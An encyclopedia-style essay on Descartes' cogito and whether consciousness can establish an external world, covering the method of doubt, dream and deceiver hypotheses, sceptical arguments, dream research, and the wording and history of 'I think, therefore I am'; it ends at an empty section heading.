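# Descartes' cogito and whether consciousness can verify an external world

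## The question Descartes asked and the method of doubt

The cogito is the claim that whoever is thinking cannot, while thinking, be wrong about existing. It was made by the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650), and its name comes from the Latin for his phrase "I think, therefore I am". Descartes proposed to give up every belief he could find any reason to doubt, then argue from the cogito to the existence of God and the material world. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether their existence can be established from that starting point, by his argument or any other.

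Descartes's motives were partly scientific. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains, the Aristotelian philosophers of his day held that all knowledge comes through the senses, and Descartes thought that the senses, because they sometimes deceive, could give him only probabilities. He wanted certainty for a new physics that would explain nature by the shape, size and motion of bits of matter. By 1633 he had written up much of this physics, which had the earth moving round the sun, but he held it back when the Catholic Church condemned Galileo. In 1641 he published *Meditations on First Philosophy* in Latin, for scholars. He printed with it six sets of objections from philosophers and theologians, with his replies, and added a seventh set in 1642. He often explains himself more plainly in the replies than in the book.

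The *Meditations* has six parts, and its narrator, whom commentators call the meditator, works through them as if on successive days. In the First Meditation he finds reasons to doubt nearly everything, especially material things. In the Second he discovers that he, as the doubter, must exist, and argues that the mind is easier to know than the body. In the Third he argues that God exists. In the Fourth he argues that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true. To perceive something clearly and distinctly is to grasp it as so evident that one cannot help assenting while attending to it. The Fifth adds a second argument for God and an account of the nature of bodies in general. He does not argue that bodies exist until the Sixth. Descartes took this order from the geometers, who rest each result only on earlier ones, and he put the material world last because he thought he needed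 all the earlier results to prove that it exists.

In the summary at the front of the *Meditations*, Descartes writes that no one in their right mind has ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that people have bodies. He says his arguments for material things are not much use as proofs of this, but that working through them shows they are less solid than the arguments for the mind and for God. He objects that people hold their belief in the world on worse grounds than they suppose.

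Descartes asked whether a person with nothing to go on except their own conscious thinking can establish that anything else exists.

In his reply to the second set of objections, Descartes defines thought (*cogitatio*) as everything in us of which we are immediately conscious, which includes willing, imagining and sensing as well as reasoning. A walk is not a thought, though it may begin with one, but the awareness of walking is a thought, and a dreamer lying in bed can have it. The meditator may likewise be dreaming when he seems to see a light, but he cannot be wrong that he seems to see it, and Descartes counts this seeming as thought. The person in the question therefore has all his apparent sights, sounds and pains to work with, but can doubt whether any of them come from an external world.

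### Three claims, and what "external" means

People often confuse three claims about what this stream of thought proves: that a thinker exists, that something besides the thinker exists, and that the senses are generally right.

A solipsist, who holds that nothing exists except their own mind or stream of experience, can accept that thinking proves a thinker. To refute the solipsist, one only has to show that something else exists, even if it looks nothing like the ordinary world. In the Third Meditation, Descartes reasons that if he finds in himself an idea too great for him to have caused, he is not alone in the world, and that if he finds none, he has no argument that anything else exists. He considers his ideas of bodies, animals, angels and other people, and decides that he could have all of them even if no such things existed. He concludes that only the idea of God is too great for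 him to have caused, so God is the first thing outside his own mind that he argues exists, well before any table or other human being.

The claim that the senses are generally right goes further still, because something could cause a person's experiences without resembling them. Descartes gives the example of the sun. He has one idea of it from sight, in which it is very small, and another from astronomical reasoning, in which it is several times larger than the earth. The two ideas cannot both resemble the sun, and he judges that the one from sight, which seems to come most directly from the sun, resembles it least.

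G. E. Moore pointed out in *Proof of an External World* (1939) that philosophers since Descartes have used "external things" to mean things external to our minds, which readers easily mistake for things external to our bodies. In the philosophers' sense, a person's own hands and brain are external things. The First Meditation supports this, since the meditator's hands fall under the same doubt as the fire he is sitting by.

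In its broadest sense, "external" applies to anything other than one's own mind, including God, other people's minds, and the deceiving spirit that Descartes imagines in order to make himself doubt. Someone who proved that such a spirit was feeding them every experience they had would therefore have refuted solipsism, but would have lost their reason to believe in physical objects such as furniture.

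More narrowly, "external" means matter in space, or, in the phrase Moore preferred and borrowed from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, "things which are to be met with in space". Kant had complained that "outside of us" can mean either what exists in itself, distinct from us, or what merely belongs to outer appearance. In a small experiment of his own, Moore cut a four-pointed star out of white paper, stared at it on a black ground, then looked at a white sheet and briefly saw a grey star there. Both stars appeared to him at some place in space. But anyone in the room with normal eyes could have seen the paper star, and it could have existed with nobody looking, whereas no one else could have seen his grey after-image. Double images and bodily pains are like the after-image in these respects. So the fact that an experience seems to be of something "out there" does not show whether that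 thing is external.

In a still narrower sense, "the external world" can mean the particular things one seems to see, such as this fire or this sheet of paper. A proof that matter exists would not show that these things exist, because someone who dreams of a fire may live in a world full of matter and still be wrong about the fire.

### Apples and building sites

To look for an answer, Descartes used what philosophers call the method of doubt, withholding assent from every belief he could find any reason to doubt, to see what survived. At the start of the First Meditation, he notes that he need not prove his old beliefs false, which he might never manage, or examine them one by one, which would take forever. He can instead target the principles on which they rest, because doubt about a principle extends to the beliefs that depend on it. The chief principle is that the senses can be trusted.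 His reasons for doubting it include that dreams can pass for waking life and that a supremely powerful deceiver might exist.

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes observed that nobody pulls down all the houses of a town merely to make the streets handsomer, though a private owner will often pull down his own, especially if the foundations are bad. He meant the comparison as a plan for his own opinions only, and warned that most people should not copy him. Replying later to the Jesuit Pierre Bourdin, who wrote the seventh set of objections, he compared himself to an architect on sandy ground who digs trenches and throws out the sand until he reaches rock or clay. The rock or clay stood for the existence of the thing doing the doubting.

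In the same reply, Descartes compares this method to sorting a basket of apples. Someone afraid that a few rotten apples will spoil the rest tips them all out, looks at each, and puts back only the sound ones. Descartes says people should treat the opinions they have stored up since childhood the same way, though they may end up keeping many of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) gives a good reason for doubting all beliefs at once. A belief may seem firm only because it rests on another that nobody has examined, and doubting everything together removes that support. For example, the belief that there is a fire in the room seems very firm to someone who has not yet asked whether the senses are reliable.

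The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a bulldozer analogy to explain why Descartes' doubts must be so extravagant. If a light bulldozer fails to move something, the driver can't tell whether it has hit bedrock or a large boulder, so a builder who wants bedrock should use the heaviest machine available. But there may always be a heavier one, in which case Descartes can only find ground that is so far unshaken, which doesn't show that it is unshakable. The Encyclopedia suggests that he took the all-powerful deceiver to be the strongest doubt anyone could conceive. He may have been right, but his method cannot test that assumption.

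Bourdin made the related complaint that the sceptical stories are themselves doubtful. Descartes agreed that they are, but answered that a doubtful reason for doubting can still be valid as long as one has no certain reason to dismiss it. This seems correct given the rule he started from, since a belief fails his test if one cannot rule out that it is false, however far-fetched the possibility.

### Perfect knowledge, and where the reasons must lie

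That rule makes sense only in light of the standard Descartes set for knowledge. In a letter of 1640, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes conviction, where some reason remains that might lead us to doubt, from knowledge (*scientia*), which is conviction based on a reason so strong that no stronger reason can ever shake it. Commentators call the second "perfect knowledge". His example of the atheist geometer shows how much the two differ. Descartes allows that an atheist can clearly know that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. He denies that this is *scientia*, because the atheist would have no answer to the suggestion that he is being deceived even about what seems most evident to him. A belief can therefore fall short of *scientia* and still be reasonable. In the First Meditation, Descartes calls his old opinions highly probable and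 says that it is much more rational to believe them than to deny them.

The definition refers to the firmness of a conviction but not to its truth. Descartes even asks what it would matter to us if something of which we were unshakably convinced appeared false to God or an angel, and was therefore "absolutely speaking, false". It matters a good deal for the question about the external world, because one could accept that a person can never be argued out of believing in bodies and still wonder whether there are any. Descartes needs a further step from what he cannot doubt to what is true, and he tries to supply it with the truth rule of the Fourth Meditation, that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true.

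On the usual reading, Descartes is an epistemic internalist, meaning he holds that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer's own awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this partly to his method. For almost all of the *Meditations*, the meditator supposes that he is dreaming, so he cannot cite the fire or his healthy eyes as evidence, only what he finds by inspecting his own ideas. The demand for perfect knowledge also favors internalism. If a belief were justified by some fact hidden from the believer, then for all the believer could tell that fact might be missing, and a reason for doubt would remain. However, Michael Della Rocca reads Descartes as partly an externalist, and John Carriero disputes the idea that Descartes confines the thinker to mental representations.

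"Externalism" is the name of two separate views, both of which bear on whether consciousness can verify an external world. Epistemic externalism is the view that what makes a belief knowledge, such as the reliability of its source, need not be accessible to the believer's awareness. Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A philosopher can hold either view and reject the other.

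### Two objections to the method

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, wrote the fifth set of objections, available with Descartes's replies in modernised English as Gassendi and Descartes's *Objections to Descartes’s Meditations, and his Replies* (2006). Gassendi approved of clearing away prejudices but saw no need for the pretence. He asked why Descartes did not just say briefly that he regarded his previous knowledge as uncertain. Treating it all as false, he thought, replaced the old prejudice with a new one and forced Descartes to invent a deceiver when he could have pointed to the weakness of human nature. Gassendi added that nobody would believe Descartes had really convinced himself he was asleep.

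Descartes replied that a brief statement would be perfunctory. People readily agree to drop their preconceptions but then drop none, he argued, because they do not see the beliefs they have accepted as true as preconceptions. Pointing to the weakness of our nature does not help either, since it amounts to saying that we make mistakes because we are prone to them. He defended supposing false things by noting that astronomers imagine an equator, geometers add lines to their figures, and a person straightening a bent stick bends it the other way. In a later letter in the same collection, he described the policy more soberly as neither affirming nor denying anything one had previously affirmed or denied until one had examined it afresh.

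Descartes is best held to the more moderate version of his method, the First Meditation's rule of withholding assent from doubtful beliefs. To help himself follow the rule against the pull of habit, he pretends for a while that his old beliefs are false. Gassendi's objection applies to this pretence, not to the rule, which stands even if the pretence fails for some readers. Bourdin took the same confusion of the two further. He argued that anyone who must treat a doubtful claim as false must affirm its opposite, which is also doubtful, and so must go round in circles forever. Descartes answered that he meant only to give doubtful claims no more regard than false ones.

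More than two centuries later, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, a founder of pragmatism, raised a stronger objection. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he argued that we cannot begin with complete doubt because we begin with all the prejudices we actually have, and a maxim cannot dispel prejudices that it does not occur to us to question. Cartesian doubt is therefore "a mere self-deception, and not real doubt", and the Cartesian will not be satisfied until he has formally recovered every belief he formally gave up. Peirce compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole in order to come down along a meridian. He accepted that people sometimes come to doubt what they used to believe, but said that they then have a positive reason.

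Descartes had already answered part of this. He agreed that doubt needs reasons, and said in the letter about Gassendi that he had put the principal reasons for doubting into the First Meditation for that purpose. He also agreed that the doubt does not reach heartfelt beliefs or actions, and wrote that he was concerned with attaining knowledge, not with action. He told Gassendi that the ancient sceptics whose friends had to keep them from falling off precipices deserved to be laughed at, and elsewhere he called insane a man who starved because he could not be certain that his food was not poisoned. In the *Discourse* he gave himself a provisional code of conduct, which he compared to a house to live in while one's own is being rebuilt. The code included obeying the laws of his country and sticking firmly to a chosen course, as a traveller lost in a forest should keep walking in one direction.

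Peirce could still reply that a bare possibility is not a positive reason for doubt. Descartes comes close to conceding this in the Third Meditation, where he calls the doubt that depends on a deceiving God "very slight, and, so to speak, metaphysical". A very slight reason is enough for someone who wants knowledge that nothing could ever shake, but it may be no reason at all for someone who wants to know whether to believe in tables. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these people one takes to be asking the question.

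Peirce also objected that Descartes makes the individual consciousness the final test of certainty, which he thought pernicious, and these replies do not answer that objection. He argued that scientists treat a theory as provisional until competent people agree on it, whereas metaphysicians rely on private conviction and agree only that metaphysics is certain. He thought reasoning should be like a cable made of many slender fibres, not like a chain that fails at its weakest link. He also denied that we have any power of introspection, holding that we know our own minds only by inference from external facts. If he is right, anyone who tries to prove the external world from consciousness has already relied on that world to find out what is in consciousness.

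## Doubt about the senses: illusions, dreams and the deceiver

Descartes gives his reasons for doubt in three stages, each undermining beliefs that survived the one before. He begins in the First Meditation with ordinary mistakes: his senses have sometimes misled him, and it is prudent never to trust completely what has misled us even once. In the Sixth Meditation he gives examples, including towers that looked round from a distance but square up close, huge statues that looked small from the ground, and people who still felt pain in an arm or leg they had lost.

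Mistakes like these give Descartes reason to doubt only his beliefs about tiny or distant things. He is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a sheet of paper, and he can't see how misjudging a tower gives him reason to doubt that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), the general reliability of the senses survives such errors because we can usually correct them by taking a closer look. Anyone who takes a closer look is still trusting the senses. Descartes says that to doubt the paper in his hand, he would have to resemble the madmen who insist that they are pumpkins or have earthenware heads.

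Then he remembers that he has often dreamed of sitting by the fire in his robe when he was lying undressed in bed. He tries to reassure himself by moving his head and deliberately stretching out his hand, and tells himself that nothing in sleep is so distinct. But he recalls that similar thoughts have fooled him in his sleep, and he concludes that no certain sign distinguishes waking from sleeping, so he can no longer be sure of the paper, the fire or his own hands.

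At this stage Descartes still leaves room for matter. A painter who invents a siren or a satyr combines the limbs of real animals, and even a painter who invented something wholly new would have to use real colours. Descartes reasons that dreams must also draw on something real, so even if heads and hands are imaginary, there may still be shape, size, number, place and time. He decides that physics, astronomy and medicine are doubtful because they deal with composite objects. Arithmetic and geometry seem safe, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

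Descartes then asks how he knows that an all-powerful God is not deceiving him, so that there is no earth, no sky and no extended thing, yet all of them seem to exist just as they do now. Such a God could also make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. One reply is that a good God would not allow this, but a good God would presumably not allow occasional mistakes either, yet Descartes makes them. To readers who would rather deny that such a God exists, he answers that if he came about by fate or chance, then the less powerful his origin was, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he always goes wrong. A modern reader might object that creatures who were always wrong about fires would soon die out, but that objection relies on biology, which Descartes has already put in doubt.

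The malicious demon of the *Meditations* appears only after this argument is complete. Descartes pretends it exists so that he won't slide back into his old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the deceiving God and the demon as one hypothesis, though some commentators count two. In the encyclopedia's account, the underlying worry is that our minds might be faulty, whatever made them.

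Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher, wrote the third set of objections to the *Meditations*. He accepted the argument about dreams but was sorry to see such an original thinker publish "this old stuff", which Plato and other ancient writers had already discussed. Descartes replied that he had never presented it as new, and that a medical writer has to describe a disease before explaining the cure.

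### Dreaming now and always dreaming

Descartes' remarks about dreams raise two doubts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Now Dreaming Doubt and the Always Dreaming Doubt. The first is whether he is dreaming now. The second is whether the experiences he calls waking ever come from things outside him.

If Descartes can't tell whether he is dreaming now, he can't be certain that the paper he seems to see is real, but he may still have spent most of his life awake among real fires and sheets of paper. He can raise the same doubt about any single experience without supposing that all of them are false together. The Now Dreaming Doubt therefore threatens his knowledge of the particular things he seems to see, but it does not by itself give him a reason to think that there might be no material world.

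The Always Dreaming Doubt gives Descartes a reason to doubt that the paper he seems to hold exists, even if he is fully awake. In the Sixth Meditation, he says he does not believe the things he seems to sense in sleep come from objects outside him, and he did not see why he should believe this of the things he seems to sense when awake. In both cases he is aware of the experience but not of what produced it. In the Third Meditation, he suggests that some faculty of his own mind, as yet unknown to him, might produce all these experiences, as he supposes happens in dreams.

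Commentators disagree about whether Descartes meant to raise the Always Dreaming Doubt. The Encyclopedia finds strong textual evidence for it but notes that this is not the standard reading. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes asks where waking experience comes from, not whether he is awake, and a solipsist could accept everything he says in that passage. Its wording is hard to explain unless he meant to raise the doubt.

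### Closure and underdetermination

Modern philosophers usually restate these doubts using a sceptical hypothesis, a situation in which experience would be just as it is but ordinary beliefs would be false. Dreaming is an awkward choice, because a dream can happen to be true. Descartes might dream that he is holding a sheet of paper while he is actually holding one. Lutz, who adapts the sceptic's reasoning to moral beliefs, points out that one common form of the argument works only with a hypothesis that is incompatible with the ordinary belief. The deceiver can supply such a hypothesis, in which Descartes has no hands, there is no paper, and a deceiver gives him exactly the experiences of a man holding a sheet of paper by the fire. Many recent writers replace the deceiver with a computer that stimulates a brain in a vat.

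One version of the argument relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows a claim, and knows that it entails a second claim, is able to know the second:

1. Descartes cannot know that he is not a handless victim of the deceiver.
2. If he knows that he is holding a sheet of paper, then he can know that he is not a handless victim of the deceiver.
3. Therefore he does not know that he is holding a sheet of paper.

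The other version relies on underdetermination, the situation in which the evidence supports a belief no better than it supports a rival incompatible with it:

1. Descartes has no reasons that favour his belief that he is holding a sheet of paper over the hypothesis that he is a handless victim of the deceiver.
2. If he knows that he is holding a sheet of paper, then he must have reasons that favour this belief over that hypothesis.
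3. Therefore he does not know that he is holding a sheet of paper.

Pritchard argues in *The Sources of Scepticism* that the two arguments have different requirements, although they look almost the same and philosophers often treat them as one. The closure argument requires Descartes to know that there is no deceiver. The underdetermination argument requires only that he have better reason to believe in the paper than in the deceiver. A person can have better reason to believe one thing than another without knowing that the other is false. For example, someone with strong evidence that it will rain tomorrow has better reason to expect rain than sunshine, but may not know that it won't be sunny.

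A critic can therefore answer one argument without answering the other. Some philosophers reject the second premise of the closure argument, holding that Descartes can know about the paper without being able to know that no deceiver exists. This view belongs with the wider case for "Knowing the world without first proving it from within". But even if they are right, they have not answered the underdetermination argument, because they have not given him any better reason to believe in the paper than in the deceiver.

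The second premise of the underdetermination argument is much harder to reject. Pritchard imagines someone who claims to know he is sitting down while admitting he has no better reason to think he is sitting than standing. Such a claim sounds absurd, so critics usually attack the first premise.

The sceptic supports that premise by comparing two people. One is really holding a sheet of paper by the fire, and the other is a double whom the deceiver has given the same experiences. Neither could tell his own experiences from the other's. Many philosophers find it obvious that the man with the paper can't have better reasons for his belief than his double does. Pritchard rejects this in the end. He thinks someone who sees a sheet of paper can have a reason that his double lacks.

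Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, thinks there is a simpler reply. He suggests that the first premise may rest on the general principle that experience can never favour a claim over a rival that also fits the experience. But then experience could favour a belief over all its rivals only if no rival fitted it, and so only if the experience guaranteed that the belief was true. Nobody except a sceptic has any reason to accept that. Smith also gives a counterexample. If someone rolls a fair die and it lands out of sight, they have more reason to think that it shows a number from one to five than a six, although what they have seen fits both.

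The sceptic can try a narrower principle, that experience can never favour a claim over a rival that entails the experience. The deceiver story entails Descartes' experience because it includes a description of it. Smith answers that anyone can turn a rival that merely fits the experience into one that entails it, by adding a description of the experience. For example, "the die shows a six" becomes "the die shows a six and I have just had the experience of rolling it out of sight". The narrower principle therefore rules out just as much as the broader one.

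Smith treats the closure argument more gently. Its first premise might rest on the principle that nobody can know a claim if its being false would entail the experiences they are having. This principle does not directly rule out Descartes' knowing that he is holding a sheet of paper, because if he were not holding one, he might be out for a walk and not have the experience of holding one. The sceptic therefore needs closure to get from Descartes' not knowing that there is no deceiver to his not knowing that he is holding the paper. A critic can reject the principle, or accept it and reject closure.

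Smith's case against the sceptic has a limit. We can judge the chances of rolling a six because we know about dice, but the deceiver hypothesis puts everything Descartes knows in doubt. Pritchard had made a similar point about brains in vats. He argued that we cannot answer the sceptic by saying that nobody has the technology to keep a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. Smith thinks this argument relies on the same suspect principle about experience. He seems right that the sceptic needs to argue for the first premise. But he does not say what favours the paper over the deceiver, and he thinks critics of the sceptic do not have to.

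Descartes himself would not need either principle, because he wants perfect knowledge and his experience leaves open the possibility of a deceiver.

### Are dreams like waking?

Both of Descartes' doubts about dreams depend on the premise that dreams can be like waking experience. This could mean that some dreams still seem just like waking in retrospect, or only that they seem so while they last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes meant the former, but the doubt is as strong on either reading. The second claim seems right, because Descartes' meditator wants to know whether he is dreaming now, and being able to tell tomorrow doesn't help him much.

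A well-known objection is that the dream argument refutes itself. To say that dreams resemble waking experiences, one must tell the two apart before comparing them. But if Descartes is right that no sure sign distinguishes them, he can't have told them apart reliably, so he can't justify his premise that they are alike.

Some versions of the argument do fail for this reason, including any that begin "I know that I have had dreams exactly like this". Descartes avoids the objection in the Sixth Meditation. He says there that he can think of himself as sometimes having, while asleep, any sensory experience he has ever thought he was having while awake. He speaks only of what he has *thought* was waking and what he can *think* of as sleep. Everyone draws some distinction of this kind, and he can start from it without claiming that anyone draws it correctly.

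The American philosopher Ernest Sosa rejects the likeness premise. *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (Soteriou, 2017) quotes his description of the orthodox view, on which dreaming and waking states are "intrinsically alike, though different in their causes and effects". Sosa holds instead that to dream is to imagine. In his example, if a lion chases me in my dream, it does not follow that a lion chases me while I am dreaming. Sosa argues that, in the same way, if I believe something in my dream, it does not follow that I believe it while I am dreaming. On this view, a man who dreams that he is holding a sheet of paper only imagines believing that he is holding it.

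Hamdo (2025), in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, explains how Sosa argues against the sceptic from the premise that sleepers do not really judge. Suppose Descartes asks himself whether he is awake. If he judges that he is awake, he must be right, and if he judges that he is not, he must be wrong. If he suspends judgement, he passes up an answer that he knows would be correct if he gave it. Sosa concludes that "I think, therefore I am awake" is as good as "I think, therefore I am".

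Hamdo replies that the sceptic does not need dreamers to have real beliefs, only that a dream feels like believing and that the dreamer is immersed in it and did not choose it. This reply seems strong. Sosa can show that if Descartes is judging, he is awake, but Descartes also has to know that he is judging and not merely dreaming that he judges. On Sosa's own account, the dreamer would also seem to himself to be judging.

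Sosa's comparison with the cogito has another weakness. Descartes counts imagining as thought, so someone who only imagines things while asleep is still thinking. So "I think, therefore I am" is sound even in a dream, but "I think, therefore I am awake" is sound only if "think" means something narrower than Descartes meant. Sosa's view also does not help against the deceiver, who could mislead people who are awake and have real beliefs.

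### The test of memory

At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes calls his earlier doubt about sleep ridiculous and offers his own test for telling waking from dreaming. He says that memory never links dreams to the rest of life as it does waking experiences. If a man suddenly appeared and then vanished, and Descartes had no idea where the man had come from or gone, Descartes would reasonably take him for a phantom. He is sure he is awake when he can tell where things came from, where they are and when they appeared, and can connect them without a break to the rest of his life. He should also check that his senses, memory and understanding do not contradict one another. His experience of holding the paper by the fire passes if he remembers sitting down, picking it up and the other events that led to it.

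Hobbes objected that a man might dream that his dream fitted a long series of past events. Descartes answered that a dreamer cannot really connect his dreams with his ideas of past events, though he may dream that he does. He added that the dreamer will easily recognise his mistake when he wakes.

This concedes most of what Hobbes wanted. If someone can dream of passing the test, then seeming to pass it does not show that they have passed it. Descartes says the dreamer will find out later, but this does not help someone who wants to know now whether the paper is real. People also do not always find out easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with narcolepsy, a disorder in which sleep intrudes on waking life, can believe for days or weeks that something they dreamed was real, and have sometimes got into legal trouble by acting on it.

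Hobbes also objected to Descartes' claim that all certain knowledge depends on knowing God. He argued that either an atheist cannot use memory to tell that he is awake, or a person can know that he is awake without knowing God. Descartes replied that an atheist can infer from his memories that he is awake, but cannot be sure that the test is reliable unless he knows that a God who does not deceive created him. This reply depends on whether Descartes can prove that there is such a God, which is covered in "Descartes' own argument from the mind to bodies". Descartes admits that even with God's help, people often have to act before they have time to check so carefully.

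Hobbes took a different approach in *Leviathan*, in a passage that *Second Paper Topics*, a Pomona College philosophy handout, asks students to weigh against Descartes. Hobbes wrote that when he is awake he knows he is not dreaming, though when he dreams he thinks himself awake. He has shown that the dreamer's mistake does not prove that the waking man is mistaken too. Similarly, a drunk man may be unable to tell that he is drunk, but it does not follow that a sober man can't tell that he is sober. Descartes can answer that the sober man needs some mark of his sobriety that the drunk man would not also seem to find. Hobbes does not explain how the waking man can tell that he is awake.

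### What experiments have found

The likeness premise is partly a claim about what dreams are like, which scientists have studied. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that people who are sound asleep have no experiences at all, so a dream report does not describe anything they went through in the night. Daniel Dennett later suggested that dreams might be ready-made false memories inserted on waking. If either were right, there would be no dream experience for waking experience to resemble.

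Sleep researchers now have good evidence against both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people woken from REM sleep, a stage with rapid eye movements and brain activity like that of waking, reported dreams about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for other sleep. Better evidence comes from lucid dreamers, who know while dreaming that they are dreaming. From 1978 onwards, experimenters asked such people beforehand to move their eyes left and right in a set pattern once they realised they were dreaming, and then recorded those movements while they slept. Other researchers used the signals to time actions inside dreams. Some actions took slightly longer than in waking life, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dream arrives all at once on waking.

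In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues went further and put yes-or-no questions and simple sums to people in REM sleep, who answered by moving their eyes or contracting facial muscles. They tested 36 people, some with little experience of lucid dreaming, in laboratories in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands. One man, asked for eight minus six, moved his eyes left and right twice. Between them, six people correctly answered 29 of the 158 questions that the team asked after dreamers had signalled that they were lucid. Most of the questions got no answer. Some dreamers heard a question as a voice from outside the dream, and others heard it as part of the dream, for instance coming from a radio.

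These results count against the strongest reading of Descartes' claim that there are no signs of dreaming, since some dreamers do notice that they are dreaming. They also count against one proposed way of telling that one is awake. Thomas Grundmann, as the Encyclopedia reports, suggested that people who can reflect critically have good reason to think that they are awake, and many dream researchers do regard dreaming as a state of impaired reasoning. *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*, a blog post, describes their view that we fail to notice that we are dreaming because we are hardly thinking rationally at all. Konkoly's dreamers could do sums and follow instructions they had received before falling asleep, but they also knew that they were dreaming. The evidence against Grundmann's proposal would be stronger if people often reasoned carefully in their sleep and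 wrongly concluded that they were awake.

Other experiments concern how people tell seeing from imagining. In 1910 the American psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to look at a point on a glass screen and picture an object there, such as a banana or a leaf. Without telling them, she had a matching coloured shape projected on to the back of the screen, just bright enough to see. Except when someone mishandled the apparatus, none of the roughly two dozen people realised that they were seeing anything. They thought they were imagining the shapes, though some were surprised that their banana stood on end when they had meant it to lie flat.

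In 2023 the neuroscientists Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming ran a modern version of Perky's experiment online with more than 600 people. They gave each person only one critical trial, because anyone who notices a real image once will expect more. People imagined tilted stripes while watching visual noise, and the experimenters sometimes faded a real pattern into the noise. People were more likely to say the pattern was real if they had been imagining the same one, whereas Perky's subjects had mistaken real shapes for imagined ones. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, and treats the result as real if it is strong enough to cross a threshold. In 2025 they and two colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people doing a similar task. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real,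 even when they were wrong.

If this is how the brain works, nothing in an experience itself shows whether its object is seen or imagined, and vivid enough imagination would be mistaken for perception. This supports Descartes' premise, but only to a limited extent, because the experimenters used faint patterns, and people who confuse faint stripes may never confuse an imagined fire with a real one in full view.

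None of these experiments can answer the sceptic. Perky knew that her subjects were mistaken because she controlled the projector, and Konkoly's team knew that their dreamers were asleep because they could watch the recordings. In both cases the researchers had to trust their own senses. A person who doubts whether waking experience ever comes from outside will also doubt the projectors, sleeping volunteers and brain scans, and Descartes could be dreaming that he had read about them.

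A sceptic also cannot use the experiments to prove that we know nothing about the external world, because anyone who relies on them has accepted that laboratories and brains exist. Descartes' premise does not depend on the experiments. He needs only to be able to suppose that any given experience he takes for waking is a dream.

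## How "I think, therefore I am" works

By the end of the First Meditation, Descartes can no longer be sure that the fire, the paper or his own hands exist. He begins the Second by looking for one thing he cannot doubt, and compares himself to Archimedes, who asked for one fixed point in order to move the whole earth. He concludes that he cannot doubt his own existence.

Descartes worded the cogito differently in four works. The best-known version is in the *Discourse* of 1637, which he wrote in French. He says that while trying to think of everything as false, he noticed that he, who was thinking this, had to be something. He took "I think, therefore I am" (*je pense, donc je suis*) as the first principle of his philosophy.

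The sentence "I think, therefore I am" does not appear in the *Meditations* of 1641. The meditator there has persuaded himself that there is no sky, no earth, no minds and no bodies, and asks whether he has thereby persuaded himself that he does not exist either. He answers that if he persuaded himself of something, he certainly existed. He then supposes that a powerful deceiver is at work on him, and answers that he must still exist in order to be deceived. Descartes concludes that the statement "I am, I exist" is necessarily true whenever he says or thinks it. The passage has no "therefore", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it is the one place where Descartes spells out the reasoning that "therefore" stands for elsewhere.

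The Latin *cogito, ergo sum* appears in Descartes' textbook, the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he says it is a contradiction to suppose that what thinks does not exist while it is thinking. In *The Search for Truth*, an unfinished dialogue published after his death, the starting point is doubt, as in *dubito, ergo sum* ("I doubt, therefore I am").

### Augustine's version

Augustine, the North African bishop and theologian, used similar reasoning some twelve centuries before Descartes. In *City of God*, he says that we exist, know that we exist, and delight in both, and that no illusion can trouble us about these things because we do not learn of them through the bodily senses. To a sceptic who asks whether he might be deceived, he replies, "If I am deceived, I am". He reasons that someone who does not exist cannot be deceived, so he cannot be deceived in believing that he exists.

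When a correspondent pointed out the passage in Augustine in 1640, Descartes went to the town library to read it. He wrote back that Augustine uses the argument to prove that we exist and then to find an image of the Trinity in us, whereas he himself used it to show that the "I" that thinks is an immaterial substance. He added that the inference was so simple that it could have occurred to anyone.

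Jaakko Hintikka (2021), in *Cogito, ergo sum*, a Portuguese translation of his 1962 paper, argues that Augustine noticed only that nobody can think without existing, while Descartes also noticed that a person who tries to think that he does not exist defeats himself. This contrast seems too sharp. Augustine applies his argument to the very belief that he exists, and Barnett, in the recent paper *Cogito and Moore*, finds both ideas in Augustine. Descartes' use of the argument is more clearly new. Augustine uses it to dismiss a sceptical objection in the middle of a discussion of the Trinity, while Descartes first tries to doubt everything and then tries to rebuild all his knowledge from the one belief that survived.

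### Why the doubt fails

When Descartes doubts that there is a fire in the room, his doubt has no bearing on whether there is one. But doubting is a form of thinking, so if he doubts that he is thinking, he must be thinking. He could not think without existing, so he cannot be wrong that he exists while he is thinking.

The deceiver gives Descartes no reason to doubt his own existence, because a deceiver needs someone to deceive. The same is true of the other sceptical hypotheses, since a lifelong dream needs a dreamer and someone must have the experiences that the computer feeds to the brain in a vat. Some commentators, including Janet Broughton and Edwin Curley, think the cogito works because any reason Descartes could find for doubting his existence already presupposes it. Barnett agrees that this fits *The Search for Truth*, but thinks it fits the *Meditations* less well, because the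 passage ends by stressing that "I exist" is true whenever Descartes thinks it.

The word "necessarily" in the *Meditations* can mislead. Descartes does not say that he is a being who had to exist. If his parents had never met, he presumably would not have existed. What is necessary is the connection:

Necessarily, if I am thinking that I exist, then I exist.

It is necessary that if I am thinking, then I exist, but it does not follow that if I am thinking, then my existence is necessary. Similarly, it is necessary that anyone who is married has a spouse, but nobody has to have a spouse.

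### Walking, names and last Tuesday

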